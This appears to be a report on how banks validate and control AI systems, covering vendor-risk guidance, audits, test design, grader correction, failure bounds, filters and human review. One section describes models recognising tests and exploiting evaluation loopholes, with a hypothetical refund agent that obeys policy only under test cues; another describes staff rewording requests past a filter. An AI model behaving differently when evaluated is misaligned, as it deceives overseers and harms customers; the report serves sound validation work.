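Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that under existing rules, a model nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating and so faces stricter requirements. As a result, supervisors most want explanations for the models that lack them. The paper suggests that authorities scale explainability requirements to the risk of each use and tailor explanations to the audience, since customers and supervisors need different things. A bank might have to use several explanation methods together, and its developers might have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one in various scenarios.

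They would go further and let a bank use a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler models. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as frequent repeat tests, human oversight and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme situations. For calculating regulatory capital, supervisors might allow such models only for certain types of risk, or set a stricter floor on the results.

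This exception would suit a machine-learning scorecard. The bank could run the new and old scorecards on the same 10,000 loans and see whether the improvement justified the loss of clarity. The exception suits a foundation model less well, because the model's explainability gap is not limited and the bank has no simpler model to compare it with for drafting a policy on working from home. The paper concludes that because banks don't know how developers trained these models, they may be able to use them only for low-risk activities. That seems right for a decision that people can't check afterwards, but too strict where the evidence is a page of accounts that an employee can read.

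### The third-party proposal of September 2026

For a vendor's model, the general guidance on vendors matters too. On 11 September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third parties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal has four components: identifying risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. It omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks.

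None of the changes that Morrison Foerster describes is specific to AI providers. The general provisions would apply to an AI developer as they would to any other third party, but some of them fit awkwardly. The agencies would class a relationship as higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances, with a material likelihood of that happening. This test covers a vendor whose service fails, but it may not cover a foundation model that answers every request on time and omits one allegation of fraud in fifty, because such omissions are not obviously a disruption.

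The agencies would also accept that a financial technology partner may not be permitted to share certain information a bank asks for, and that the bank may decide other factors make up for this. A bank could make the same argument about undisclosed training data by pointing to its own tests of the summariser, but it could not do so for the loan officers' unreported task, which it has not tested.

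The proposal would also relax record-keeping. Under the 2023 guidance, the agencies expect banks to keep an inventory of all third-party relationships. Under the proposal, banks could decide not to keep extensive inventories of limited-risk relationships, such as clerical and office support. A bank might classify an AI office assistant as office support, even if 200 uses depend on the same vendor. The OCC's examiner framework (2026) places vendor risk under assurance, alongside testing and audit, so a national bank should still expect examiners to ask what evidence it has about its AI vendor.

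These terms may change. The agencies extended the comment period from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance only when they finish the new one. The final text will be non-binding, and the bank will remain liable for what its vendors do when they perform regulated banking activities.

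On the day they published the proposal, the regulators also addressed vendor secrecy directly, but only for core service providers, the firms that run banks' central account-processing systems. Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that the regulators want more supervisory oversight of these firms, which they say sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Similar oversight of AI developers could give examiners information that a single bank has little power to demand.

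### Dividing the work with outside auditors

If 100 banks each spend 40 working days validating the same foundation model, they spend 4,000 days in total, and none of them sees the training data. One auditor could instead spend 400 days on the model, which is ten times as long as any single bank and a tenth of the banks' total. The vendor might also show an auditor bound by confidentiality what it won't show 100 customers. Each bank would then validate only its own uses of the model.

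The FDIC is working on something similar for bank vendors in general. Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, reports that the agency is in early discussions with trade groups about a body to certify technology providers. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) summarises a draft term sheet of July 2026, under which independent assessors would check vendors against published standards and banks could consult a register of those that passed. Taking part would be voluntary. The draft mentions "model-" specific products, which could include foundation models, but Clark Hill asks whether the body would have the expertise and agility to certify the newest technology. The agencies' third-party proposal would let banks use work of this kind.

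PYMNTS's *Reusable FinTech Certification Could Streamline Bank Due Diligence* (2026) describes the certificates as covering the standardised portions of due diligence. That limit is sensible because an auditor can examine the vendor's security, handling of customer data and selection of training material, and the findings are the same for every bank.

The objection is that each party may do its part well while nobody examines the combination. Mittal (2026) argues in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin* that certification can't account for the specific risks that arise when two companies work in partnership. The same argument applies when a bank adds its instructions to a foundation model. Suppose an auditor certifies that the model usually declines to answer when it lacks the information. The bank then builds its refund agent on the model and adds the instruction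 "always give the customer a decision". The agent receives 10,000 requests a month, and 300 of them concern situations the refund policy doesn't cover. About 30 such requests are among the bank's 1,000 test cases, but the graders skip them because the policy gives no correct answer. The auditor's report and the bank's report are both accurate, even though the agent makes up a rule for 300 customers every month.

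The bank can close much of this gap if the auditor states the exact version, settings and instructions used for each result. The validator then lists every difference in the bank's installation, such as the added instruction in the refund example, and reruns the affected tests on the complete system. The auditor may not want to hand over its test questions, since developers could train on them once they circulate, but it could itself run them on the bank's installation.

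This repair takes perhaps a few days for each use, and it makes the division of work worthwhile for the summariser and the refund agent. It helps much less with the staff assistant, because each time an employee tries a new task, their prompt creates a combination that the auditor never tested and the bank's validators don't know exists.

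## Testing outputs and reading the results

A bank that can't see how a vendor built its model has to rely more on outcomes analysis. For a credit scorecard, the bank can compare predictions with whether borrowers repaid. A complaint summary has no such outcome, so someone has to check it against the original letter. For the results to mean much, the validator first has to decide which letters to test and what counts as a mistake.

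### Building a test set

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one approach from bank validators. Two of the five authors worked at Wells Fargo, and one of those two also co-wrote the Wells Fargo framework. The method is designed for systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents, such as a bank's policy library.

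Software first turns each passage in the library into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. It then groups neighbouring passages into topics and samples some from every topic. A language model writes questions about each sampled passage, including some that need a single fact and others that require the system to combine several passages.

Suppose the library has 10,000 passages, and 50 of them are about the accounts of customers who have died. A random draw of 200 passages would include about one of the 50. If the validator instead draws ten passages from each of 20 topics, this topic gets ten. The validator then has to weight each topic's results by that topic's share of real questions, or the overall error rate will be wrong. Before launch, the bank can only guess those shares.

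Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend similar clustering where a bank has no labels that divide its texts into groups. Other developers have also used language models to draft tests. *Banking Done Right* (2025) reports that the team behind Ryt AI, a retail banking assistant, had a model write 2,000 test conversations, which experts then reviewed and refined. However, a model may write tidier questions than customers do. For the complaint summariser, last year's letters are a better source of tests.

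The method depends on a limit to what a tester has to cover, and Sudjianto and colleagues chose document-based systems because the document collection sets that limit. When a loan officer pastes a company's accounts into the staff assistant, there is no collection to divide into topics, so clustering can't produce tests for the task.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Under the summariser's use statement, the bank must suspend the summariser if more than 1 in 100 checked summaries omits an allegation of fraud. Suppose 4 percent of complaint letters allege fraud. The summariser could omit a quarter of these allegations and stay within the limit, because the other 96 percent of letters have no allegation to omit. The bank should instead count omissions per 100 letters that allege fraud.

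An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a pilot at an unnamed global bank, where language models drafted sections of credit memos from company filings, research and internal figures. The pilot team counted a sentence as a hallucination if the permitted sources did not support it, even if it was true, because the bank needs to trace every claim. Human graders found a rate of 1.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.2 percent for Meta's Llama 4. But analysts read whole sections, and if a section has 20 sentences and the faults are independent, 28 percent of Gemini's sections and 48 percent of Llama's would contain at least one unsupported sentence. The pilot team did not record sample sizes, so chance may explain some of the difference between the models.

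The bank also has to choose how to count refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refused some science questions. The score on one graduate-level science test was 93.18 percent when an older model answered the refused questions in its place, but 55.56 percent when the tester counted refusals as failures. The refund agent may be right to pass a doubtful case to staff, so the bank should record refusals separately and decide which were justified.

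Even a one-word answer can be hard to mark. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave a small Google model a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The rules in the prompt made this borrower a medium risk. When the researchers also asked for an explanation, some answers began with "High risk" and changed to medium risk further down. Every answer to that prompt was right if the whole text was marked. A bank whose software copied only the first line into a customer's file would have to mark the answers that began with "High risk" wrong.

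### Marking the answers

Ali and colleagues want at least two practitioners to mark each output without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, with a third to settle disagreements. They would use a measure for approval only if Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, reaches 0.6. The discount is large when faults are rare. Suppose two graders each fault 5 summaries in 100, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100, but would agree on about 90 by chance alone. Kappa is therefore only 0.37, and the bank would need to rewrite its list of errors.

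Human marking is also slow. If two graders each spent five minutes on every summary, marking 10,000 summaries would take more than 1,600 hours of work. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore use embeddings to do much of the marking. For each sentence in an answer, their software finds the most similar sentence in the source, and a low similarity suggests that the model invented something. To look for omissions, it finds the most similar sentence in the answer for each sentence in the source.

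Similarity can miss a contradiction, because two sentences that differ only by a "not" share nearly all their words. The method also uses a language-inference model to check whether one text follows from another. Another measure of completeness is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn the distribution of meanings in the source into the distribution in the answer. But the paper's simplified formula averages the distances between all pairs of sentences, so even a perfect copy of a varied letter would score badly, because each sentence is far in meaning from most of the others.

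The validator then calibrates these scores against human marks in two stages. A regression first converts each score into the probability that a person would pass the answer. Conformal prediction then identifies the answers that a person should check. Using a separate set of human-marked answers, the validator chooses a cut-off so that the correct mark's probability is at or above it for 90 percent of the answers. A mark is plausible if its probability reaches the cut-off, and answers with two plausible marks go to a person. If the cut-off is 30 percent, an answer with an 85 percent chance of passing has one plausible mark, a pass. An answer with a 60 percent chance of passing goes to a person, because its 40 percent chance of failing also exceeds the cut-off.

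This 90 percent guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the ones people marked, and it holds only on average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an exact guarantee for each subgroup is generally impossible with a finite sample. If 4 percent of letters allege fraud, the software could misjudge every one of them and still be right about 90 percent of letters overall.

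### Correcting an AI grader

Sudjianto and colleagues avoided using one language model to grade another because they thought that the two might share misconceptions and that a bank would struggle to explain the grader's decisions. More recent teams have accepted AI graders with added checks. The position paper *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) calls for multiple graders, written marking schemes and checks on agreement and auditability. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking tasks, an AI grader reached 88.2 percent accuracy against bankers' marks. The bankers agreed with one another 84.6 percent of the time.

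Even an accurate grader can give a misleading total when faults are rare. Suppose an AI grader flags 60 of 1,000 summaries, or 6 percent. From earlier checks, the bank knows that the grader catches 80 percent of faulty summaries (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97 percent of sound ones (its specificity). The flagged share combines real faults and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

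Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 = 3.9 percent.

About 39 summaries are faulty. The grader correctly flags 31 of them, misses 8, and wrongly flags 29 sound ones. Nearly half of the 60 flagged summaries therefore need no fixing, and a developer would waste any time spent trying to fix them.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If people checked 300 sound summaries to estimate the specificity, its standard error is about one percentage point. The corrected rate would be 1.3 percent with a specificity of 95 percent and 6.3 percent with a specificity of 99 percent. The bank also can't assume that figures from complaint summaries apply to answers about loan agreements.

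Ali and colleagues recommend prediction-powered inference, which corrects the AI grader's results without separate estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. The grader marks every output, and people mark a random subset. The validator then takes the grader's average over all outputs and subtracts the average difference between the grader's marks and the human marks on the subset. For example, suppose the grader flags 6 percent of 10,000 summaries. People mark a random 500 of them and flag 20, while the grader flags 31 of the same 500. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.8 percent.

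The method is meant to let a bank evaluate hundreds of outputs while paying experts to grade tens, but this grader is not accurate enough for that. With its sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 97 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.85 points. The 500 human marks alone would give 0.87, so the 10,000 machine marks add almost nothing. If the grader had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent, fewer than 100 human marks combined with the machine marks would be as precise as 500 human marks alone.

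### Weak segments, changed inputs and repeat runs

An average fault rate can hide a group of cases that the system handles badly. To find such groups, Sudjianto and colleagues split the results by one property at a time, then by two. In this example, the validator splits the 1,000 summaries by the length of the letter and the product it concerns.

| Letters | Number | Faulty summaries | Fault rate |
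|---|---|---|---|
| Long, about mortgages | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Long, about other products | 170 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Short, about mortgages | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Short, about other products | 680 | 17 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% |

Splitting by length alone would show a fault rate of 10 percent for long letters, and splitting by product alone would show 9 percent for mortgages. Neither split would show that the faults are concentrated in long letters about mortgages. A validator who tries enough splits will also find some groups with high fault rates by chance, so the next step is to check this result by marking perhaps 200 new long letters about mortgages.

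The validator also changes the inputs. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest adding spelling mistakes, inserting contradictory information and asking about topics outside the collection. Garcia-Lorite and Merino kept the borrower and the rules the same but worded the question in five ways, running each version 100 times at each of three levels of randomness. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording. Telling the model to review the debt-to-income ratio did not reliably help, and sometimes made the answers worse. The bank controls the wording of its instructions to the summariser, but 40 loan officers may each phrase the same question to the staff assistant differently.

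The position of an instruction can also matter. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to name the best album ever. At the highest level of randomness, it named Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82 percent of 50 runs. When an earlier message mentioned that the user disliked the album, the share fell to 4 percent. When that remark was in the same message as the question, the model never named the album in 300 runs. A validator therefore has to test the refund agent's instructions in the exact layout customers will encounter, since a different layout may make a control look stronger or weaker than it is.

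Repeat runs can also reveal rare answers. When an earlier message had ruled out the album, 50 runs produced seven different answers and 300 runs produced eleven. An answer that comes up on average once in 200 runs has a 78 percent chance of not appearing in 50. These experiments used one small model, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino present them as illustrations of the method.

A validator learns much less from running one task three times than from running three different tasks once each. In *BankerToolBench*, the best model passed 16 percent of tasks on an average run and 13 percent on all three runs. If every task had had the same independent 16 percent chance of passing on each run, only about 0.4 percent would have passed all three. The actual figure was much higher because the model could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

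### What zero failures can show

Suppose the validator tests the staff assistant on 3,000 independent requests, drawn at random from the tasks it is meant to do, and finds no failures. The validator can then say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. If the rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16 percent.

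At 2 million requests a month, a failure rate of 0.1 percent still means about 2,000 failures. Validators can also infer little about rare tasks from the bound, because the assistant could get all 20 of the month's loan-agreement checks wrong and add only 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate.

To set the same bound for each of 200 task types, the bank needs 3,000 clean tests of each, or 600,000 in total. Marking them at five minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one employee. The validator would then have 95 percent confidence only in each bound separately. To have the same confidence that all 200 hold at once, the bank would need about 8,300 clean tests per task under a standard correction, or nearly 1.7 million in total.

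The summariser is easier to test. To show that it omits fewer than 1 percent of fraud allegations, the bank needs to test about 300 letters that allege fraud and find no omissions. The bank receives 800 such letters a month, which is 4 percent of its 20,000 complaints. A random sample of 1,000 complaints would contain only about 40 of them, so the validator should sample fraud letters separately.

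An imperfect grader loosens these bounds. If people dismiss false alarms but the AI grader catches only 80 percent of real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after zero confirmed failures in 3,000 tests is 0.125 percent.

### The share of use that nobody tested

The calculation so far assumes that the tests come from the same population as real requests. The staff assistant breaks this assumption whenever an employee invents a task. Let u be the share of real requests that fall outside the tested domain, and b the bound on the failure rate inside it. The overall failure rate is

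(1 − u) × rate inside + u × rate outside.

The tests show that the rate inside is at most b. They show nothing about the rate outside, which could in principle be 100 percent. So the most the bank can guarantee is

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × b + u.

If 5 percent of requests fall outside the tested domain and b is 0.1 percent, the bound is 0.095 percent plus 5 percent, or about 5.1 percent. That allows roughly 102,000 failures a month.

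| Share of use outside the tested domain | Bound after 3,000 clean tests | Bound after 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

With u at 5 percent, running a thousand times as many tests improves the guarantee by only a tenth of a percentage point. Reducing u to 1 percent improves it by four points. The validator would therefore do better to spend the next month finding out what employees use the assistant for than adding tests of tasks already on the list.

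The bank also has to estimate u. If the validator reads 1,000 random requests from a pilot and finds 50 outside the tested tasks, the estimate is 5 percent, but the true share could easily be 6 percent because of sampling error. The share can also grow as employees discover new uses, which is one reason to sample live requests after launch.

### Assumptions that would tighten the bound

Nobody expects the assistant to fail at every untested task. A validator could assume, for example, that the failure rate outside the tested domain is at most ten times the bound inside it. That assumption alone would lower the overall bound from 5.1 percent to 0.145 percent, but the tests do not support it.

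Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*, what kind of assumption would be enough for a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. Apart from sampling error, their result is

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½ × distance between the domains + λ.

The distance measures how much the two populations differ in ways that matter to the kind of classifier in use. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve across both domains, so it is small if one rule works well in both. Suppose the old error is at most 0.1 percent, the distance term is 2 percent and λ is 1 percent. The failure rate outside is then at most 3.1 percent, and if u is 5 percent, the overall bound is 0.25 percent.

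A bank could apply this reasoning when it extends a narrow classifier from one group of customers to another. It can use the new customers' data to estimate the distance before it knows any correct answers, but it needs some of those answers to estimate λ. For a task that employees haven't invented yet, the bank has neither the data nor the answers. The staff assistant also writes text instead of sorting cases, and its jobs, such as checking a loan agreement and translating a letter, differ in more than the customers involved. The validator can use the theorem to identify what information is missing, but not to calculate a number for the assistant.

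A model that has done well on 200 varied tasks may do well on the next one. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defends a version of this idea, arguing that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of trying to measure its intelligence. In the paper's theorem, testing n tasks instead of one shrinks the gap between measured and future performance by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would narrow it tenfold.

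The theorem assumes that the tested and future tasks come from the same distribution, and the paper describes the guarantee as covering "unseen but related tasks". The bank's 200 tasks are the ones that employees reported or developers thought of. Tasks invented later are not a random draw from the same pool, and may well be more unusual. The theorem also concerns average performance, so a model could do well on most new tasks and still fail at checking loan agreements. The paper's own comparisons give another reason for caution, since models that led on abstract reasoning puzzles did not necessarily lead on practical tasks.

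Breadth does make a 100 percent failure rate outside the tested domain implausible, and the bank can measure how much breadth helps. It could set aside 20 of its 200 tasks at random, predict their results from the other 180, and compare the predictions with the actual results. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a similar check for rankings of AI agents, testing whether a ranking holds for cases outside the original sample. The paper treats a random split as the weakest form of the check, where "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". A harder check would use the next 20 tasks that employees invent. If the assistant handled 19 of them well, the bank would have good reason to expect fewer than 102,000 failures a month, but couldn't guarantee it.

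### How far benchmarks predict financial work

Public benchmarks give a bank evidence, with little effort, about tasks it has not tested itself. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, sorts 452 benchmarks into 41 kinds of work and then into 38 areas of banking. Hudson warns that a model that leads a general knowledge test may do worse at compliance reasoning based on documents. A bank can use this classification to decide which models to try, but how useful it is depends on how closely the benchmarks resemble bank work. According to *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), financial benchmarks mostly test single, static tasks, often with simulated or rewritten data.

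*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) distinguishes answering a finance question correctly from producing work that a regulated process can accept. *BankerToolBench* shows how large the gap can be. Lau and colleagues worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build 100 tasks that took people five hours on average. Agents had to find data and produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. The best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, met just over half of the marking criteria but passed only 16 percent of tasks by a standard close to "needs light edits". Bankers judged none of the outputs ready to send unedited.

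Some failures would be hard to detect with short questions. One agent added $75 million of cost savings to a company's revenue, and another deck gave the same company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201 billion on the next. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that more than half of the bankers would use the work as a starting point, which makes the result less damning for a bank that wants first drafts. Experts also outscored models on the 25 long financial modelling tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026).

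Both studies date from April 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. On Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, a later leaderboard with different tasks, the best agent passed 71.3 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. Old failure rates can mislead a bank as much as old success rates, so a validator should rerun the tests on the version the bank is buying.

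Recent rankings can also conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came second and GPT-6 Astra fourth on Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*. On an archived finance-agent benchmark from Vals AI, an independent tester, the same models came 28th and 34th. The scores were closer than the ranks suggest, with fewer than four percentage points between 17th and 34th place, but a bank that shortlisted the top five models would have made different choices depending on the leaderboard. Roig (2025), a large study cited by Ali and colleagues, found that leaderboard rank poorly predicted performance on routine business tasks. Small changes to prompts and tool messages shifted accuracy by large factors.

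The most relevant benchmark for the loan officers is Vals AI's *CorpFin*, a private test of how well models understand long credit agreements. Vals AI stopped running it on new models because performance had saturated, even though the top score was 73.19 percent. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, but the benchmark's retirement does not mean the problem is solved. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* argues that no financial system should go into production on benchmark scores alone, and these results support that.

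### When a model recognises a test

This evidence is reliable only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that testers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result. A bank's system might also follow the rules more carefully during validation than with customers.

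A refund agent's tests can easily contain cues that they are tests, such as customers with names like Test Customer 14, balances of exactly $1,000, or a payment tool that never moves any money. Suppose the agent follows the refund policy whenever it detects such cues. After 3,000 clean tests, the validator has a bound only for requests that contain them. Real requests don't, so they all lie outside the tested domain, and u and the guaranteed bound are both 100 percent. More tests of the same kind would not lower the bound.

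The validator can remove the obvious cues by building tests from old requests and sending them through the same software that customers use. The validator should replace private details but leave in spelling mistakes and odd amounts. Running obvious and disguised versions of the same cases can then show whether the cues mattered. If the agent mishandles 1 percent of 1,000 obvious tests and 4 percent of the 1,000 disguised ones, the difference is much too large to be chance, and the bank should discard the lower figure.

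Even if the two rates match, the agent may have recognised the disguised tests from cues the validator overlooked. A pilot with real customers avoids most of this problem. The agent handles their requests, while an employee checks each refund before the money goes out and each refusal before the customer hears about it.

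## Limiting what the system may be used for and may do

If a bank can't test everything its staff might ask an AI system to do, it can try to restrict them to the uses it has tested. This is the usual response to an unbounded use domain, and it would directly reduce the share of use that is untested.

Some controls use software to make anything outside a known set of uses or actions impossible, so the validator can list or sample what remains. Other controls only make misuse rarer.

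| Control | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Who can use the system, and which files it can open | What those people ask it to do |
| Fixed templates | The instructions | The documents people upload, and what they do with the answer |
| Restriction to one task | The task | The inputs, which the bank can usually sample |
| Input and output filters | Only exact patterns, such as card numbers | Anything the filter misjudges |
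| Human review before use | Nothing | Errors the reviewer misses |
| Limits on an agent's data, tools and payments | What the agent can open, do and spend | What it tells customers, and whom it refuses |

### Access rights, templates and single-task tools

Suppose the bank restricts the staff assistant to 500 employees. At 50 requests each, they send 25,000 requests a month instead of 2 million, and 500 people are easier to train than 40,000. But each of them can still type any request. If the 500 include the 40 loan officers who compare accounts with loan agreements, those officers can still use the assistant for that task, which hasn't been tested. Restricting which files the assistant can open is more effective, because an assistant without access to customer files can't quote from them unless an employee pastes one in.

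A template replaces the empty text box with a form. A loan officer might choose "check a debt limit" from a menu, upload the loan agreement and the borrower's accounts, and select a year. The software then sends the model the same instructions every time, and a validator can test them on past loans. If the developers add a field labelled "anything else?", users can again ask the model for anything. Even without that field, an officer could upload a document that contains a typed question, and the model might answer it. An employee could also paste the result of a harmless "summarise a report" form into a credit memo.

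The complaint summariser is more restricted. The complaints system sends it each letter and files the result, so no employee can type an instruction. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a process in which the bank periodically tests whether such controls are still present and effective. Repeating the tests matters because a developer might add a chat box to the summariser a year later, which would turn it into a second staff assistant.

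### What a filter lets through

A filter is meant to recognise and block forbidden requests or answers. Suppose 3 percent of the staff assistant's 2 million monthly requests, or 60,000, are out of scope. A filter that catches 95 percent of them blocks 57,000 and lets 3,000 through. If it also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other 1.94 million, it stops 19,400 legitimate requests, about one in four of all the requests it blocks.

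The filter may still be worth having. If validators have tested the whole permitted domain and can show that the model fails on at most 0.1 percent of requests there, they can guarantee an overall failure rate of at most about 3.1 percent without the filter. With the filter, only 0.16 percent of the requests that reach the model are out of scope, and the guaranteed maximum falls to about 0.26 percent.

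That improvement depends on the 95 percent figure, which the bank can measure only on out-of-scope requests that somebody has thought of. If the filter's tests left out the kinds of request that make up half of the 60,000, and the filter catches only 40 percent of that half, 19,500 requests get through instead of 3,000. Employees can also reword a blocked request. If each new version had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, an employee who tried 14 versions would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through.

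Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model on a related task, sorting software tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting files. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's labels matched those of human annotators exactly for 69 percent, and for 90 percent when only the main action counted. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on ordinary ones.

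A scope filter is also difficult to apply because the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. A loan officer may type "summarise these accounts" to prepare for a meeting or to decide on a loan.

Adding a second filter helps if the two make different mistakes. Two independent filters that each catch 95 percent would let only 150 of the 60,000 through. But if both run on the same foundation model, they will probably miss many of the same requests.

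### How many errors reviewers catch

The bank could also have a person check each output before anyone uses it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reviewers often miss errors, although the results vary widely between tasks.

The closest parallel to an employee approving a drafted reply to a customer is an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. They caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

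People can be much better at catching some kinds of error than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables. The workers caught 82 percent of mistyped figures and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to apply the rules for a valid figure.

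A loan officer who checks the assistant's work faces similar errors. A debt figure that differs from the one in the accounts is like a mistyped number, but to decide whether the agreement counts leases as debt, the officer has to apply a rule. Loan officers know their subject better than the online workers did, so they would probably catch more than 31 percent of the rule errors, though they would catch few if they only matched numbers.

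Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no consistent difference. When workers had to type in the correct value for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer that were correct. A bank should therefore avoid a review screen on which approval takes one click and rejection requires filling in a long form.

Reviewers may not know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Two of each person's tasks contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A bank therefore can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers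 how sure they are.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one study, individuals missed more than half when one case in ten was a target. In the earlier example, 3.9 percent of complaint summaries were faulty, so a reviewer would read about 25 sound summaries for each faulty one.

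Reviewers may also treat strict and lenient errors differently. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague, but corrected lenient grades at similar rates in both cases. An employee who reviews the refund agent's decisions might similarly stop a careless payment but let a wrongful refusal stand.

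In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. A bank should therefore fix discriminatory advice in the system itself rather than rely on loan officers to correct it.

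Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The frequent errors in those notes may have kept the reviewers alert.

At that fault rate, the complaint summariser produces 780 faulty summaries a month. Reviewers who miss two-thirds of them would miss 520, while reviewers as effective as those in the note-taking research would miss about 96. Either way, they have to read the original letters, which takes time. In a simulation that *For the record* also cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 20,000 summaries would take 1,500 hours, or the work of ten employees, and the summariser may not save that much time. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from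 a firehose’* (2026) describes the same bottleneck in other organisations, where AI produces drafts faster than experts can check them.

A bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting, say, 50 faulty summaries in a month's work, then removing any they miss. If reviewers catch 35, their catch rate is about 70 percent, give or take 13 points. Planting errors also makes faults less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's, give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have workloads that leave time to think.

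### Approving actions and supervising them

A person can approve an agent's actions in advance, or watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The OCC treats these as separate controls in its examiner framework. According to Morrison Foerster, "human-in-the-loop" generally means review and approval before an agent acts or anyone uses an output, while "human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring with the authority and "practical ability to intervene". A bank may choose between them based on the number of cases the agent handles and much the same factors that set its risk tier.

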